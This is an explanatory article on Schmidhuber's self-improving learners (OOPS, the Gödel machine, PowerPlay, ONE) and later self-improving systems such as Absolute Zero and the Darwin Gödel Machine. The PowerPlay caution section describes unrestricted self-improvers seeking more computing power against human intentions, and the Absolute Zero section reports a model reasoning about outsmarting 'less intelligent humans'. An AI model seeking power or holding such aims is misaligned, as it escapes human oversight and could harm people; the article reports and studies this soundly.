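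OOPS is also limited to problems whose solutions it can test quickly, whereas judging a robot's behaviour may take the robot's whole lifetime. Schmidhuber addressed this in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving, from a formal description of its hardware, software and goal, that switching now is more useful than continuing to search. *Goedel Machines* explains that the machine can use OOPS to look for a proof, because proofs are quick to check. A proof lets it judge behaviour it has no time to try out, but the machine cannot make an improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

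## PowerPlay: a solver that invents its own tasks, 2011 to 2026

OOPS needs someone else to choose and order its tasks. PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber described in December 2011 and published in a journal in 2013, chooses its own. He drew the idea from infants, who seem to keep setting themselves small problems, such as finding out what happens when they move their fingers, and to lose interest once they know the answer. The skills they learn this way can later help them solve problems that others set.

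A PowerPlay system has a solver, which is the current program or neural network and must keep solving every task learned so far. Each task consists of a label that the solver can read and a procedure that checks whether it has succeeded. To add a task, the system goes through these steps:

1. Generate a candidate program and give it a limited amount of time.
2. Let this program invent a new task and a changed version of the solver.
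3. Let it try to show that the old solver fails the new task, that the changed solver succeeds, and that the changed solver still solves every earlier task.
4. If it succeeds, store the task, adopt the changed solver and start again. Otherwise try another candidate.

Suppose a solver has only memorised that 2 + 3 = 5. Adding 4 and 5 then counts as a new task. If the solver has learned a general procedure for addition, it can already add 4 and 5, so the system has to look for another task, such as multiplication.

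PowerPlay searches pairs of tasks and solvers, which far outnumber solvers alone, but it may still advance faster because it can pick an easy task. A task can include limits on time and storage, so solving an old task faster or with less code counts as a new task, provided the gain exceeds a set minimum. The search therefore adds new skills or simplifies old ones, depending on which is quicker at the time.

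In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber writes that a practical general solver "does not need to be universal and asymptotically optimal", but should work well on a given machine, constant factors included. He calls the task search greedy because it accepts the first pair that passes the checks. A long run of easy tasks can therefore delay harder ones that would have been more useful. His earlier theory of creativity describes an agent that plans ahead to maximise its future learning progress, but the theoretically optimal version is impractical.

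### Checking that the solver forgets nothing

The obvious check is to test the changed solver on every earlier task, which takes longer as the list grows. Schmidhuber proposes several ways to reduce this work, including recording which parts of the solver, such as individual connections in a neural network, each task uses. If a change affects parts used by only four of 100 tasks, the system needs to repeat only those four tests. The search tends to find such changes first because they are quick to check, and as a result the solver tends to divide into fairly independent parts.

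Another way is to freeze old code and only extend it, as OOPS does, so that earlier tasks don't need retesting. In principle, the system could also search for a formal proof that the new solver keeps all the old skills, as a Gödel machine would.

A robot cannot reset the world to repeat a test, so PowerPlay stores a record of what the robot perceived and did, and checks that the new solver responds to the recorded inputs with the same actions. The guarantee against forgetting therefore covers only the recorded situation. If a door the robot has learned to open begins to stick, opening it counts as a different task.

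Schmidhuber also describes less strict versions. One adds up the time and storage that all tasks require and accepts any change that lowers the total by at least a set amount, even if the solver loses an old skill. Another requires only that the probability of forgetting stay below a threshold.

When PowerPlay runs on OOPS, each candidate program has three parts. The first computes a task, the second changes a copy of the solver, and the third tries to show that the pair is acceptable. If it succeeds, OOPS freezes the program, the task, the solver and any record of the solver's behaviour.

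The usual bound for Levin search still holds, but it only limits how long PowerPlay takes to find some acceptable task, which may be useless. With OOPS, the user at least chooses which tasks the solver learns.

### The problem of trivial tasks

Schmidhuber himself raises the obvious objection that PowerPlay could store the answer to each new task in its own unused piece of storage. Such tasks are quick to check because they leave the old solutions untouched, so a greedy search might keep inventing them forever.

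He replies that storage runs out. From then on, the system can add a task only by compressing earlier solutions, so that one short piece of code serves several tasks. He expects this compression to begin much sooner on many kinds of machine, because tasks that reuse existing code will often be easier to find than tasks that need new code. He gives no proof and says experiments are needed.

The storage limit alone is a weak safeguard, since a gigabyte would hold ten million trivial tasks if each took up 100 bytes. The more important part of the reply is the expectation that reuse will be quicker, but whether it is depends on the programming language and the kinds of task available. Even a compact solver may have learned nothing of value, because a list of arbitrary facts can supply new tasks until storage runs out.

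### The first experiments

In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested the method on two small neural networks. The first network labelled points in a square with 0 or 1. Each new task was to flip the label of a pseudo-random point without changing the labels of points learned earlier. About half of the search time went into simplifying the network by shrinking its connection weights. A straight line separated the two labels at first, but the boundary became more curved as tasks accumulated. The labels were arbitrary, so the network was learning the kind of list described in the objection.

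The second was a self-delimiting recurrent network. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can compute over many steps, and this one had a neuron for ending the computation. The network received 25 brightness values from an 81-by-81-pixel window on a photograph of the Swiss city of Lugano, with finer detail at the centre of the window. It could move the window up, down, left or right by up to 81 pixels at a time.

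To invent a task, the system generated a set of numbers as a new input and checked whether the network would stop within a time limit. If the network did not stop, the system changed a few connections at random until the network stopped on the new input and still gave the right results on all the old ones. The internal state in which it stopped became the goal of the new task. The goals therefore had no meaning outside the network, and the system did not have to find anything in particular in the photograph.

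In eight hours on an ordinary computer, the network learned 67 new sequences of actions, each up to 27 steps long. The other 273 of the 340 self-set tasks it completed consisted of simplifying the network. Over time, the earlier skills tended to use fewer connections and fewer movements.

The network had 1,120 connections. The system tried changing between one and 15 of them at a time, and successful attempts changed 2.9 on average. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that new skills reuse most of what the network has already learned, and that the search for a new skill need not slow down in proportion to the number of old ones. But a typical task used about 600 connections, so the average connection was used in more than half of the tasks. Recording which connections each task uses therefore saves much testing only when the search finds changes to the less used connections.

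The experiments included no tasks from outside. Srivastava and colleagues only hypothesized that a system would learn such tasks faster after a period of PowerPlay. Schmidhuber had already conceded that PowerPlay would not help with some outside tasks, and that the self-invented skills might even slow the search for their solutions. The experiments showed that the loop runs and preserves old skills on a small scale, but not whether it produces a more useful problem solver.

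### A warning about unrestricted versions

Schmidhuber ends his description of PowerPlay with a section headed "Words of Caution", where he advises against releasing a general version on a network of internet-connected computers, especially if it could control physical devices and acquire more computing power. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, which keeps doing roughly what its author wrote, PowerPlay systems would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, "only driven by a desire to increase their general problem-solving capacity". He compares this drive to the way many people seek more power once they have met their basic needs, and warns that it could sometimes conflict with human intentions and could also harm the systems themselves.

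The warning follows from the design, because the loop rewards any gain in ability without testing whether people want the new skill. Schmidhuber suggests that users can steer the system in a useful direction by restricting the set of possible tasks or adding tasks of their own. But each restriction removes some of the generality that the method is meant to achieve.

### One network for all skills

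Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, applied the principle to a single recurrent network, ONE, that keeps learning throughout its life. Learning to act by trial and error is slow, whereas imitating recorded behaviour is comparatively easy with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The design uses trial and error only for new skills:

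1. Make a copy of ONE and let it learn a new task by trial and error. Give equal time to a second copy that starts from the original, untrained network.
2. Record the successful behaviour of whichever copy learns the task.
3. Retrain ONE to imitate this record and the records of all older skills that are still worth keeping.

The untrained copy, modelled on the fresh programs in OOPS, is a precaution in case earlier learning has made ONE unsuited to the new task. ONE is retrained without further action in the world, which Schmidhuber compares to dreaming. Retraining can also connect skills to instructions. For example, one copy might learn to walk to the north-east corner of a maze and another to the north-west corner, both ignoring the spoken commands they hear. During retraining, ONE could learn which command belongs to which behaviour.

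The design drops PowerPlay's strict guarantee. Retraining reduces forgetting, but Schmidhuber does not expect it to compress all skills perfectly in a limited time, and he relies on repeated rounds to improve the result. The report contains no experiments. It presents PowerPlay as a general way to order tasks and adds a simpler method, which skips any task that takes too long and returns to it after ONE has learned others.

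### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

By 2026, several AI companies had taken up recursive self-improvement (RSI), the aim of Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. In his technical note of September 2026, Schmidhuber calls OOPS "asymptotically optimal RSI for curriculum learning", where a curriculum is an ordered series of tasks. He lists it alongside the Gödel machine and his work on artificial curiosity, which led to PowerPlay. His summary does not mention the speed prior, which has no procedure for improving itself.

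OOPS meets only part of the definition he gives in the same note. In true recursive self-improvement, he writes, the initial learning algorithm is a program that can change its own code in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only useful changes. Programs in OOPS can alter their own search probabilities, but they cannot replace the Levin search. In 2011 Schmidhuber suggested that PowerPlay's solver could help propose the next task and the next solver, which could bring PowerPlay closer to the definition. A better solver would then also be better at finding its successor, although the rule for accepting a successor would stay the same.

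In the note, Schmidhuber also considers self-improving software already practical, but he thinks full recursive self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. None of the three methods meets this condition.

This emphasis on physical machines matches his new role at Sakana AI, where he is to help guide the laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The company wants to combine language models with world models, which predict the consequences of actions, and to use them in robotics and manufacturing. According to Sakana AI (2026), he argued in his keynote at its Tokyo symposium in October 2026 that a learner needs an "artificial scientist" that devises its own experiments. He said that babies gather the data they need by acting, not by downloading the World Wide Web.

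Schmidhuber expects this kind of curiosity to take AI far beyond the laboratory. In his essay in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he predicts that "many curious AIs that invent their own goals will quickly improve themselves", limited only by computability and physics. He adds that space is hostile to humans but suits properly designed robots, and has far more resources than the Earth's biosphere. PowerPlay's experiments offer little support for this forecast of what such machines would choose to do, since the most ambitious goals a system set itself there involved moving a window over a photograph.

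### Language models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to invent programming tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to work out one of the three from the others, and the system runs the code to check the answer. The system judges a proposed task by having the model attempt it several times. A task that the model always or never solves earns no reward. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task solved in one attempt out of four earns 0.75.

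Like PowerPlay, this method looks for tasks that are new to the solver but within its reach. Its results provide some evidence on the question that Srivastava and colleagues left open. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on outside tests of programming and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the previous best model of its size, which had trained on tasks selected by people. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it set itself only tasks about code.

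The comparison with PowerPlay has limits. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, whereas PowerPlay is meant to start from scratch. Training the model to propose better tasks also contributed little. In a test with a more general model, skipping this training and only prompting the model for tasks lowered the final average by just 1.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues give up PowerPlay's guarantees. Their system stores every valid task, whether or not the model can solve it, and never checks that training has preserved all earlier skills. The more general model's score on one programming test fell from 73.2 to 71.3, although its overall average rose. They also report a worrying case that recalls Schmidhuber's warning, in which a different model trained the same way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and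 less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves itself in a different way. It begins with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run software. The agent examines its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code, but the language model does not change. The system gives each new version a programming test and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

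After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements also worked with other language models. With a newer model, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

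Like PowerPlay, the system repeatedly changes a solver, tests it and builds on the result, but it uses a fixed set of tests chosen by people instead of inventing its own tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the tasks along with the agent as future work. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with test results, because proving that a change will help is impossible in practice. The system also accepts changes that PowerPlay would reject. An agent that does worse than its parent can stay in the archive and become the starting point for a better one. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestry included two such declines. A version of the system that always continued from the latest working agent did worse, so on these tests a strict rule against declines in performance might have prevented the largest gains.

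The method for choosing which agent to modify also stays fixed, so the self-improvement is incomplete by Schmidhuber's definition. Later systems address this. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes the success of an agent's descendants into account when choosing which agent to modify next.

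### Influence and priority

Zhang and colleagues present their system as an attempt to realise Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and cite his 1987 thesis among the early outlines of self-improving AI. Sakana AI states that his vision "directly shaped" the system. The company has an interest in the claim, since it helped to develop the system and was announcing his appointment, but the paper supports it as far as the Gödel machine is concerned.

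The link between PowerPlay and *Absolute Zero* is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea of a system that generates its own training tasks to two of Schmidhuber's works, including the PowerPlay report. They describe one agent inventing questions for another, which resembles his 1997 betting game more than PowerPlay. They credit him with an early form of the idea but don't show that their algorithm came from his.

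In the 2026 note, Schmidhuber writes that his thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement and gave definite form to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about an "intelligence explosion". The thesis was largely a sketch, however, and even if it came first, later researchers may have reached similar ideas independently.
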